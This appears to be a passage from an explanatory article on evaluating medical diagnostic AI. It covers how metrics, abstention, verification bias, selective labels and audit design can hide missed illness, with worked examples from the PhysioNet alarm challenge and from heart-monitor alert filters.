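They recommend reporting the AUROC together with a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which a later section explains. The AUROC alone is not enough. If someone divided every ADNEX risk by 100, no woman would reach the 10% threshold and the model would in effect classify everyone as healthy, but its AUROC would still be 0.91. The calibration plot would clearly show the change.

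Some researchers reject the AUROC for rare diseases and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. They argue that a tool can have a high AUROC but a very low positive predictive value, as Tool A does. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUROC measures only how well a model separates the sick from the healthy, and was not meant to reflect the consequences of errors. They also object that the precision-recall curve leaves out healthy people whom the system correctly clears. The two sides largely agree that a high AUROC doesn't make a tool useful.

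Another proper measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Lower is better. It should be compared with the score of a strategy that ignores the patient, because giving all 10,000 people the same 1% risk scores 0.0099, which looks excellent. The three-group model scores 0.0069. The scaled Brier score includes this comparison by giving the constant guess 0 and a perfect model 1. The three-group model gets 0.30 on that scale.

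### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge

PhysioNet, an online archive of medical signals, runs a yearly competition for algorithms. The 2015 competition is a useful test case because its organisers had thought about missed events and built a penalty for them into the score. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, describe how they collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms from intensive care units in four hospitals. At least two experts reviewed each alarm. Competitors had to write a program that silenced the false alarms and kept the true ones, and the organisers scored each program by

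Score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN).

TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN false alarms silenced, FP false alarms kept and FN true alarms silenced. Au-Yeung and colleagues used this formula, and Tool A came last under it in the running example.

Of the 750 training alarms, 292 were true, or 39%. *Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction* (Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah, 2020) counts 294. A program that silenced every alarm would be right 61% of the time, and one that kept every alarm would be right 39% of the time. The fivefold penalty in the challenge score reverses that ranking, giving 24 for silencing every alarm and 39 for keeping every alarm.

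It would not do so everywhere. Suppose there are T true alarms and F false ones, and the penalty for silencing a true alarm is w instead of 5. As a fraction, silence scores F / (F + wT) and keeping everything scores T / (T + F). Silence wins if

F × (T + F) > T × (F + wT), which simplifies to F² > wT².

So silence stops winning only when w is greater than (F/T)².

| Alarms | Share true | Score for silencing all | Score for keeping all | Penalty needed |
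|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 39% | 24 | 39 | 2.5 |
| Hidden test set | 31% | 30.4 | 31.4 | 4.8 |
| A ward with few true alarms | 10% | 64 | 10 | 81 |

On the hidden test set, which decided the winners, a penalty of 5 was barely enough. That penalty is enough only if at least 31% of alarms are true, and the share on real wards may be much lower. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that 72% to 99% of monitoring alarms are false or clinically irrelevant. Those figures include correct alarms that needed no response, which the challenge would have counted as true. But the earlier study cited by Au-Yeung and colleagues counted only false alarms, and at its rate of 88.8% the penalty would have to be about 63.

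The penalty has to be so large because the score is a ratio. If the organisers had simply added up the errors, counting each silenced true alarm w times, a penalty above F/T would have been enough, or 9 on the ward with 10% true alarms. In the ratio, the penalty is weaker for programs with lower scores. Keeping one more true alarm raises the score about 1 + 4S times as much as silencing one more false alarm, where S is the program's current score as a fraction. A silenced true alarm therefore counts about 4.2 times as much as a false alarm for a program scoring 80, but only 2.2 times as much for one scoring 30.

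Keeping every alarm also ignores the patient, so a fair test should include a useful filter as well. One of the earlier algorithms that Au-Yeung and colleagues describe removed 19.7% of false alarms for ventricular tachycardia and no true ones. Few doctors would turn it down. At the same rates on the 221 ventricular tachycardia alarms in the hidden test set, it would score 36, lower than the 44 for silencing all of them, including the 45 that were true.

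A rule that uses only the name of the alarm can exploit this. It silences every alarm for ventricular tachycardia, ventricular flutter or fibrillation, and asystole (no heartbeat for at least four seconds), and keeps every alarm for a very slow or very fast heart rate. The rule would score 52.4 on the hidden test set. That is higher than the organisers' three sample programs, which scored between 41 and 46, and higher than seven of the 24 real-time entries listed on the challenge's website, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015). It would silence 40% of the true alarms, including all 12 for real asystole.

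The winning real-time entry scored 81.39. It silenced 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones. The name-only rule would silence 87% of the false alarms, so a hospital comparing only false alarms removed would see almost no difference between the two. The challenge score separates them by 29 points. That score is reasonable for comparing good algorithms, but it is a poor test of whether a weak one is better than using no algorithm.

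In a second event, programs could also use the 30 seconds of signal after the alarm. The winner silenced 80% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones, and scored 85.04. The runner-up silenced 88% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones, and scored 84.96. The scores differ by only 0.08, so a hospital could not tell from them alone that the runner-up missed about five times as many real emergencies. Clifford and colleagues thought the 1% loss was debatable but possibly acceptable in practice, if staff could wait the extra 30 seconds.

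After the competition, researchers tuned their methods to its score. Au-Yeung and colleagues, who reported the highest published real-time score at the time (83.08), chose the penalty for a missed alarm for each rhythm to maximise the challenge score. They acknowledged that finding the true penalty would require a lengthy analysis, which they had not done. Using the score did help in one respect. Their first method for bradycardia, a very slow heart rate, kept 74% of true alarms and silenced 74% of false ones. After seeing that result, they switched to a method that kept 97% and silenced 62%, and the bradycardia score rose from 53 to 73. Given the test set's mix of true and false bradycardia alarms, plain accuracy would have risen by only about two points.

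Later PhysioNet challenges used other ways to score programs that never flag anyone. The 2019 challenge, on early prediction of sepsis, scaled its score so that a program that never predicted sepsis got 0 and the best possible program got 1. Scaling doesn't change the order of the entries, but a negative score shows that a program did worse than one that never predicts sepsis. In the 2025 challenge, programs used heart tracings to rank patients by how likely they were to have Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. The score was the share of infected patients who appeared in the top 5%. Because the quota is fixed, a program can't raise its score by flagging fewer people. On the running example, the three-group model would place about 83 of the 100 sick people in its top 500, while a random ranking would place five there. Tools A and B would tie, as they do on the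 AUROC. The quota suits a clinic that can run a fixed number of follow-up tests, but someone still has to decide whether 5% is enough.

### Refusing the hard cases

Many diagnostic systems can decline to answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes a typical rule, in which the system withholds its answer if the most likely of four diagnoses has a probability below 60%, or if the probability is spread too widely among them. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

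Letting a system decline cases is a sensible safety feature, since a doctor can look at them instead. It also makes it easy to reduce the error count. Suppose Tool B starts to decline the cases it is least sure about. In the three-group model, these are the people in the high-risk group, whose 56% risk is close to an even chance. They are also the only people Tool B calls ill.

| | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among those answered | Sick people found | Sick people missed | Sick people refused |
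|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool B answers everyone | 100% | 90 | 0.9% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Refuses the high-risk group | 99.1% | 50 | 0.5% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuses the middle group too | 94.2% | 10 | 0.1% | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Refusing fewer than 1% of cases nearly halves Tool B's error rate and stops it from finding any disease. If it also refuses the middle group, the error rate falls to about a ninth of what it was.

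The system's error rate is 0.1% whatever happens to the 585 people it refuses, but whether it harms anyone depends on what happens to them. If a doctor examines them all, the system is equivalent to Tool A, which flags exactly the same people. If nobody follows them up, 90 sick people go undiagnosed.

A report on such a system should therefore give its coverage as well as its error rate. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does this for cervical cancer screening with a risk-coverage curve. The researchers rank the cases by the model's confidence, keep only the most confident share, and plot the error rate as that share grows from a single case to all of them. They also summarise the curve by the area under it, but definitions of that area differ slightly, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. The curve also weights every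 error equally, as the plain error count does.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a 2026 study of images from inside the digestive tract and throat, shows how much a model's results can depend on the refused cases. In the hardest test on digestive-tract images, where the resolution had changed, the researchers compared the model's results on all cases with its results on the 25% it was most confident about.

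| | All cases answered | Most confident 25% answered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Specificity | 84.5% | 98.5% |
| Sensitivity among cases answered | 46.1% | 61.1% |

Every figure improves, including sensitivity. But judging by these numbers, roughly 420 out of 1,000 images were abnormal. If the model answered all of them, it would find about 190 of the abnormal ones. If it answered only the 250 it was most confident about, it would find about 55 and miss about 35, and the 750 it declined would include some 330 more. Its sensitivity across all the abnormal images would fall from 46% to about 13%. The researchers rightly conclude that the declined cases contain most of the remaining abnormalities and must go to an expert.

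Coverage can also mislead when a disease is rare. In the running example, a system that refuses the high and middle groups covers 94% of all 10,000 people but only 10% of the sick. Testers can expose this by reporting coverage separately for sick and healthy people. They can also keep refused cases in the count by scoring each refusal as a flag if a doctor will examine the patient and as a clean result if nobody will.

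## Making sure that missed illness enters the count

Every check so far depends on knowing how many sick people a system misses, and hospitals rarely have that number. When a system classifies a patient as ill, doctors order a scan, a biopsy or another reference test, and if it shows that the patient is healthy, the hospital records a false alarm. Patients the system classifies as healthy usually go home without further tests.

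Verification means using a reference test or later follow-up to find out whether a person had the disease. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give several reasons why doctors leave negative results unverified. A biopsy needs a visible lesion, so a clean scan leaves nothing to sample. Some reference tests, such as angiography for a suspected clot in the lung, are too risky for people who are probably well. Selective verification also affects published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which were biased by it.

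### The score when few negatives are checked

Suppose a hospital verifies everyone its system calls ill, and a random 2% of those it calls healthy.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on record | 495 | 40 |
| Sick people really missed | 10 | 50 |
| Missed cases on record (average) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Errors on record | 495 | 41 |
| Sensitivity among verified patients | 99.8% | 98% |

Replacing Tool A with Tool B appears to cut errors by 92%, although B misses five times as many ill people. Checking sensitivity as a safeguard would give false reassurance, because B seems to find nearly all the disease among verified patients.

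A heavier penalty for missed cases does not help much. If each missed case counts as 20 false alarms, the recorded harm is about 499 units for Tool A and 60 for Tool B, while the true harm is 695 and 1,040. The penalty would have to exceed about 570 false alarms per missed case before Tool A had the lower recorded harm. If the hospital verified no negatives at all, no penalty would be large enough to change the ranking.

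### Correcting for the patients nobody checked

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published what became a widely used correction. It treats the verified negatives as a sample of all the negatives:

estimated missed cases = all negatives × (sick people among verified negatives ÷ verified negatives).

When 2% of the negatives are verified, each sick person found among them represents 50. Multiplying by 50 turns Tool A's average of 0.2 into 10 and Tool B's average of 1 into 50, which are the true numbers of missed cases.

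Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical cancer screening study of 500 people. Of 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. Applying each group's cancer rate among biopsied patients to the whole group gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

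The correction assumes that among people with the same test result, the sick are no more likely than the healthy to have been verified. A random sample guarantees this, but doctors do not choose patients at random. For example, among the 9,910 people whom Tool B clears, they might mostly check those who look unwell.

| | People cleared | Of whom ill | Verified | Ill people found (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
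| Look unwell | 500 | 30 | 150 | 9 |
| Look well | 9,410 | 20 | 47 | 0.1 |
| All | 9,910 | 50 | 197 | 9.1 |

The simple correction now estimates about 458 missed cases instead of 50, and a sensitivity of 10% instead of 50%. It would instead understate the number missed if the patients who came back for checks were mostly people with good access to care and little disease.

If the doctors had noted who looked unwell, a statistician could correct each group separately. The 9 ill people found among the unwell-looking would become 30, and the 0.1 found among the well-looking would become 20, giving the correct total of 50. But that 0.1 is an average. About nine times in ten, doctors would find nobody ill in the well-looking group, and the estimate would be about 30. The rest of the time, they would usually find one person, who would be counted as 200, and the estimate would be about 230.

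If nobody recorded how the patients looked, even this correction is impossible. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the data whether unrecorded information influenced the choice of patients, because that information is missing.

Chance can distort the corrected sensitivity even when the assumption holds. In the example by Cronin and Vickers, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test in 435 women, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had found no missed cases among the women whose results they verified, and finding one would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%.

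### Selective labels in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to compare algorithms with human decision-makers. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe data in which earlier human decisions determined whose outcomes were observed. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant.

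In medicine, this problem affects models that learn from the results of tests doctors chose to order. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that doctors can see how much pain a patient is in or how sick the patient looks, while the model has only the recorded data. Two patients with identical records may therefore have different risks if a doctor tested only one of them.

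Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution, called contraction, that uses differences between decision-makers. In a hospital, researchers could start with the doctor who orders the most tests, because that doctor's patients have the most known results. The model would drop the tests it rated least likely to find illness until the number left matched that of a doctor who orders fewer. The researchers would then compare how many sick people the model and the second doctor each found. The comparison is fair only if both doctors see similar patients, and it gives no information about people whom even the first doctor sends home untested.

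Other corrections also have trouble with people whom every expert would confidently clear. The usual methods require everyone to have some chance of entering the labelled data, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, but these people have none.

Balachandar and colleagues point out that without outside knowledge, the untested patients might all have the disease or all be free of it. One of their remedies is to narrow that range by giving the model the disease's prevalence in the whole population. In the running example, if the hospital knew that 100 of its 10,000 people were ill and that Tool B had found 50 of them, it could deduce, without checking any negative results, that B had missed the other 50.

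The deduction is only as accurate as the prevalence figure. If the true number of sick people is between 80 and 120, Tool B's sensitivity is between 42% and 63%. A national figure may also be wrong for one hospital's patients.

### When records list undiagnosed illness as health

Developers can get around the shortage of verified patients by taking diagnoses from health records and treating everyone without a recorded diagnosis as healthy. Rastall, in *AI on AI*, describes how this can hide a missed stroke. An emergency doctor mistakes the stroke for an inner-ear problem and sends the patient home without a brain scan. Unless the patient returns to the same hospital and someone connects the two visits, the record looks the same as that of a patient who really had an inner-ear problem.

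Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, looked for missed illness in 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested every volunteer's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. They identified people whose blood values were in the range for a disease but whose records contained no diagnosis or treatment. They then trained models to choose which 10% of the people with no record of the disease to test. Some models learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the blood results.

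| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with disease-range values but no record of the disease | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these who had a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found when models learned from records | 26% | 23% | 29% |

A single abnormal blood result doesn't establish a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to diagnose anaemia from a borderline value. That explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. Even when Jeong and colleagues counted only people with more severe anaemia, the models trained on records found 48% fewer cases than those trained on blood results.

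Such records also distort the evaluation of a finished system, because a correct flag on an undiagnosed patient counts as a false alarm. Suppose doctors had recorded the disease in only 38 of the 100 sick people in the running example, the same share as for anaemia, and that the missing diagnoses were spread evenly among them. Tool A would appear to raise 551 false alarms and miss 4 people, while Tool B would appear to raise 71 and miss 19. With a missed case counted as 20 false alarms, the apparent harm would be about 630 units for A and 450 for B, so the evaluators would choose the wrong tool, B, even though they had set the right penalty.

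Waiting for later diagnoses does not always bring missed illness into the count. Jeong and colleagues compared anaemia models trained on four kinds of label. The model that best predicted who would later get a diagnosis was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia. For diabetes, which doctors record quickly and almost completely, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for blood tests.

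### Hospitals that look harder find more

Medicine had this problem before AI. American hospitals report how many surgical patients develop blood clots in the veins, and payers planned to tie money to the figure. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) studied 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four equal groups by how often each used imaging to look for clots.

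The group of hospitals that scanned least for clots did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients. The group that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000 patients, even after adjustment for patients' risk. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients, against 4.8 for hospitals with the fewest such signs).

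More clots could also lead to more scanning, and a study of this kind cannot fully separate the two effects. But many clots cause no obvious symptoms. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study in which injured patients had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors in that study had not suspected 86% of the clots the scans found, so a hospital that scanned only on suspicion would have recorded few of them.

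An audit of missed cases can create the same bad incentive. If a hospital rewards its AI team for recording few missed cases, the team can halve the number by checking half as many negatives. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the size of the audit in advance, letting someone outside the team choose the patients, and reporting missed cases as a share of the patients checked.

### Two studies of heart-monitor alerts

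An implantable loop recorder is a small device under the skin that monitors the heart's rhythm for up to three years and sends an alert when it detects something abnormal. Many alerts are false, so companies have developed AI filters that classify alerts and hide the ones labelled false from staff. Two recent studies of such filters reported large reductions in alerts, but only one checked whether the filter had hidden real events.

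In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026) followed 445 patients at four Scottish hospitals before and after the service switched on a filter made by Medtronic. The number of alerts staff had to review fell from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter suppressed 1,007 alerts, which they estimate saved 185 to 218 hours of staff time a year.

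The paper gives the reduction in alerts as both 29% and 41%. Alerts fell from 4,261 to 2,509, which is a 41% reduction. The 29% is the share of alerts that the filter suppressed once it was on (1,007 of 3,516), although the paper's abstract applies it to the larger fall. The monitors would have sent 745 fewer alerts than before even without a filter, so the filter accounts for only about 57% of the fall.

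Alexander and colleagues had no control group with which to explain the rest. A few patients may account for much of it, since 7% of patients produced over 90% of the alerts. The second period may also have been shorter than the 12 months reported, because the service switched on the filter on 25 May 2025 and the paper appeared on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months later.

The study provides good evidence that staff saw fewer alerts, but none about missed disease. Alexander and colleagues report no review of the 1,007 suppressed alerts and did not assess clinical outcomes, so every number in the paper would be the same if 50 of those alerts had been real. The filter's rules do make serious misses less likely, because they let through some important events, such as those a patient reported feeling and episodes of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) lasting over an hour.

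In *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues (2025) tested Abbott's Assert-IQ monitor and an AI filter for it. Their 135 patients also wore a Holter monitor, an external recorder that ran continuously for up to seven days. An independent laboratory marked every episode of atrial fibrillation on the Holter recordings without knowing what the implant had detected. Of the implant's 1,256 detections, 1,004 were real and 252 were false. The filter kept all the real ones and removed 183 of the false ones, or 73%.

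The Holter recorded continuously, so it also caught events that the implant had missed, about 3 of 522 episodes. A review of alerts alone cannot find these. In *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, Crespin, Rosier and colleagues (2024) had experts review 879 alerts and found that a filter made by the company Implicity had classed 7 of 516 real events as normal. They had only episodes that the monitors had already flagged, so they could count the real events that the filter dismissed but not those that the monitors missed.

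| | Scotland | Implicity | Assert-IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events the filter hid | Not measured | 7 of 516 | 0 of 1,004 |
| Real events the monitor never flagged | Not measured | Not measured | About 3 of 522 |
| Alerts reaching staff in routine care | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The Assert-IQ result has limits too. All the real events came from 39 patients, so the 1,004 detections are not independent of one another. Every patient was already known to have atrial fibrillation, whereas 99% of the Scottish patients had their monitors because of unexplained fainting. The study did not test alerts for pauses in the heartbeat, which made up 120 of the 1,007 alerts that the Scottish filter suppressed. It also tested a different company's filter, so its result does not show how well the Scottish one works.

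Abbott employed five of the Assert-IQ study's 18 authors, and nine others were consultants to the company. Implicity employed several of its study's authors. The Scottish study's authors work for hospitals and a regional innovation hub. Of these three studies, only the two with company authors checked for missed events, so independence from the manufacturer does not remove the need to check.

### Random audits of negative results

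The most direct remedy is to verify a random sample of the people the system clears. The sample has to be large because missed cases are rare among them. If auditors check n people and find nobody ill, they can be 95% confident that the rate of missed illness is below about 3/n. For Tool B the true rate is 0.5%, so auditors need to check about 600 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case.

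The last column below shows the range that would contain Tool B's estimated sensitivity in about 95% of audits. Its true sensitivity is 50%.

| Negatives verified | Missed cases found, Tool A (average) | Missed cases found, Tool B (average) | Estimated sensitivity of Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 25% to 100% |
| 600 | 0.6 | 3 | 30% to 100% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 10 | 39% to 67% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25 | 44% to 58% |

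An audit of 200 people is nearly useless here because about a third of such audits would find no missed cases. An audit of 2,000 would usually be enough to show that Tool B misses much more than Tool A, but it means giving the reference test to 2,000 people, almost all of them healthy. That may be acceptable for a blood test, but it isn't for a biopsy.

Auditing suppressed alerts is much easier because the recordings already exist and patients don't have to do anything. If experts read a random 300 of the Scottish hospitals' 1,007 suppressed alerts and found no real events, the hospitals could be 95% confident that the filter had hidden no more than eight real events in total. At the 11 to 13 minutes per alert that Alexander and colleagues assume, the reading would take 55 to 65 hours, or about 30% of the time the filter saved in a year.

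Cervical screening laboratories have long re-read negative slides to find missed abnormalities. According to PathologyOutlines' summary of the American rules, laboratories re-read at least 10% of negative smear slides before releasing the results. When a patient has a new high-grade abnormality, they also re-read all that patient's negative slides from the past five years. Under federal guidance, the people who first read the slides should not know which ones a colleague will re-read. A second reading can catch an overlooked abnormality only if the sample contains it.

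### Audits that concentrate on higher risks

Auditors can find more missed cases with the same number of tests by checking more of the people whose risk was just below the threshold. Tool B clears the 495 people in the middle group, of whom 40 are ill, and the 9,415 in the low group, of whom 10 are ill. If auditors test 200 of these people at random, they find one missed case on average. If they test 150 from the middle group and 50 from the low group, they find about 12.

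They then have to weight the two groups separately, because each person checked in the middle group represents 3.3 people and each person checked in the low group represents 188. Without the weights, if they found 12 sick people out of 200, they would estimate that Tool B had missed almost 600. With the weights, their estimate from the middle group alone would fall between 23 and 59 missed cases in about 95% of audits, which is enough to show that Tool B has a serious problem.

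The audit must always include some patients from the low-risk group. A model gives a low risk score to illness it cannot recognise, such as the malignant moles photographed without a ruler in the earlier example, so an audit guided by the model's scores would rarely check these cases. Auditors can miss fewer of them by also choosing patients based on information the model didn't use, such as a worrying symptom or a second test. The cervical screening rules similarly require laboratories to include patients with a higher than average chance of cancer.

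### Registries and later follow-up

When a reference test is too costly or too dangerous to give to healthy people, a hospital can wait for missed disease to become apparent. It can send its list of cleared patients to a cancer or death registry and learn who later had a diagnosis anywhere in the region. This covers every cleared patient instead of a sample, including those who went to another hospital. Rastall recommends tracking outcomes across several health systems for that reason.

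A registry contains only diagnosed disease, so linkage gives a minimum number of missed cases. The size of the undercount depends on the disease. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, a hospital that searched the records five years later would have found 81% of the unrecorded diabetes but only 31% of the unrecorded anaemia.

The length of follow-up matters as well, because some later diagnoses are new disease that no system could have found at the time. Jeong and colleagues found that 48% of people whose first recorded diabetes diagnosis came within a year of enrolment already had blood test results in the diabetes range when they enrolled, compared with 13% of those whose first recorded diagnosis came two to five years after. A longer follow-up catches more slow-growing disease but also counts more illness that began later as the system's errors. Screening programmes face the same choice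 when they count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

Follow-up also sets a different standard from a reference test. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple bedside test for elbow fractures. The researchers planned to X-ray patients who tested positive and to telephone those who tested negative after 7 to 10 days, but 181 patients with negative results had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to estimate what X-raying everyone would have shown, the share of patients with negative results who had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed to reach. Their estimate assumes that doctors chose the 181 without regard to how the elbows looked, which may not be true.

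They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each way of verifying patients. They add that follow-up may sometimes be the better standard because it shows whether a patient recovers untreated, whereas examining a removed appendix under a microscope can reveal slight inflammation that would have cleared up without surgery. A hospital therefore has to decide before an audit starts whether a missed case means any disease a reference test could have found, or only disease that goes on to harm the patient.

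## Setting the cost of a missed case and building it into the system

A hospital that can count every missed case still has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one. Tool A catches 40 more cases than Tool B but raises 455 more false alarms, so choosing it makes sense only if the hospital would accept more than about 11 false alarms to avoid one missed case. The running example has so far used 20, without justification.

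### Where an exchange rate comes from

An analyst can sometimes calculate the rate from trials that measured a treatment's effects. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents one in ten heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, the drug does as much good as harm for a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, because it lowers that risk by one percentage point. That 10% threshold means accepting nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If the drug prevented one in five heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5% and the rate would rise to 19. The cost of a missed case therefore depends on how well doctors can treat it, and a hospital should revisit its rate when treatment improves.

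No trial can show that a stroke is as bad as a heart attack, so somebody still has to make that judgement. An analyst can ask a doctor at what risk they would act, starting with risks where the answer is obvious, such as 1% and 99%, and narrowing the range until the doctor is unsure. Vickers and colleagues imagine a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which again gives a 10% threshold and a rate of 9 unnecessary biopsies per cancer found.

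The same question works with patients. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would agree to a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Reasonable answers differ enough to change the choice between the two tools. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* tests a model on breast cell samples and judges it across thresholds from 5% to 30%, because a single threshold would represent only one preference.

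| Decision | Threshold | Exchange rate | Tool it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering a preventive drug for breast cancer | 1.66% | 59 | A |
| Expert review of a breast cell sample, low end | 5% | 19 | A |
| Extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour | 10% | 9 | B |
| Prostate biopsy, for the man in the example | 20% | 4 | B |
| Expert review of a breast cell sample, high end | 30% | 2.3 | B |

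Much of this variation comes from what happens to a patient after a positive result. Vickers and colleagues consider a threshold of 2% or 3% hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* therefore recommends that researchers name the decision their model would inform. A hospital should name that decision before it asks anyone for a rate, because people can't judge how bad a false alarm is until they know whether it leads to a second scan or an operation.

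### Who should set it

At present, a programmer often sets the cost of a missed case. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software compares the probability of disease with a built-in threshold and gives the doctor only a recommendation, without the probability or the threshold.

Kathleen Creel, an ethicist, and colleagues object that patients differ in how they weigh an unnecessary procedure against a missed illness. They propose a short survey before the examination, asking patients about worries such as overtreatment and missed cancer. The software would show the doctor the probability, and the doctor would apply a threshold that suited the patient. Patient groups at Stanford and Washington University preferred this approach to versions that left the doctor out.

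In the running example, patients in the middle group have an 8% risk. Under this proposal, a patient in that group with a 5% threshold would have further tests and one with a 10% threshold would not, even though their scans were equally suspicious.

The proposal depends on turning survey answers into sensible thresholds, which is easy to get wrong. Stanford HAI suggests that a treatment-averse patient might have a threshold of 90%. Under the threshold formula, this means the patient considers an unnecessary follow-up nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Some people who dislike surgery may hold that view, but probably not many. A doctor can check by telling the patient the implied ratio and asking if it seems right before using the threshold.

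A hospital also needs a default rate for patients who have no clear preference. In Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, the researcher Kohane warns that medical AI can amplify the values of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers. Administrators and insurers pay for false alarms, while patients bear most of the harm of a missed illness, so a panel that sets the default should include patients and publish the rate.

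### Weighting the loss, step by step

Developers can build the exchange rate into training. Models that estimate risk usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that adds −log q for each sick person and −log(1 − q) for each healthy one, where q is the risk the model gave that person. To make missed cases more costly, developers multiply the term for each sick person by a weight w. For patients whose true risk is p, the average loss becomes

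−[w × p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)].

This is smallest where its slope with respect to q is zero, which happens when

w × p / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q), or equivalently q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p).

The left side of the last equation is the odds the model learns, and the right side is the true odds multiplied by w. If the system calls a patient ill when q is above 50%, the learned odds are above 1, so the true odds are above 1/w and the true risk is above 1/(1 + w). A weight of 19 therefore sets the threshold at a true risk of 5%.

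| Group | True risk | Learned risk, weight 19 | Learned risk, weight 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56% | 96% | 99% |
| Middle | 8% | 63% | 90% |
| Low | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

With a weight of 19, the middle group moves above 50% and Tool B becomes Tool A. But the learned figures are no longer true risks. A doctor who sees "63%" will think the patient is probably ill, even though 92% of such patients are healthy. Dividing the learned odds by 19 restores the true risk.

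The last column shows the effect of balancing the training data so that it contains as many sick people as healthy ones. At 1% prevalence, this has the same effect as a weight of 99, so developers who balance the data as a routine technical step have set an exchange rate of 99, possibly without knowing it.

### Should the cost go into the loss or the threshold?

Researchers disagree about whether to weight the loss. The alternative is to train the model to estimate risk accurately, then adjust the threshold to reflect how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

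Weighting has a clear advantage when a system outputs only a decision, because there is no threshold to move. It can also help when a model is too simple to learn everything. Suppose a model can apply only one yes-or-no test to a set of 10,000 scans, 100 from sick people and 9,900 from healthy ones. Testing for a large mass picks out 60 people, 58 of them ill. Testing for anything unusual picks out the same 60 and 400 more, and 24 of those 400 are ill.

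| | Large mass | Anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, unweighted | 280 | 347 |
| Cross-entropy, weight 19 | 2,853 | 2,442 |
| Missed cases | 42 | 18 |
| False alarms | 2 | 378 |
| Harm at an exchange rate of 19 | 800 | 720 |

Unweighted training selects the large-mass question because it gives the lower loss. Lowering the threshold later cannot correct this, because the model gives the other 9,940 people the same 0.4% risk and so flags all of them or none. Weighted training selects the better question. A model that could use both questions would not need the weight, because a 5% threshold would flag the same 460 people.

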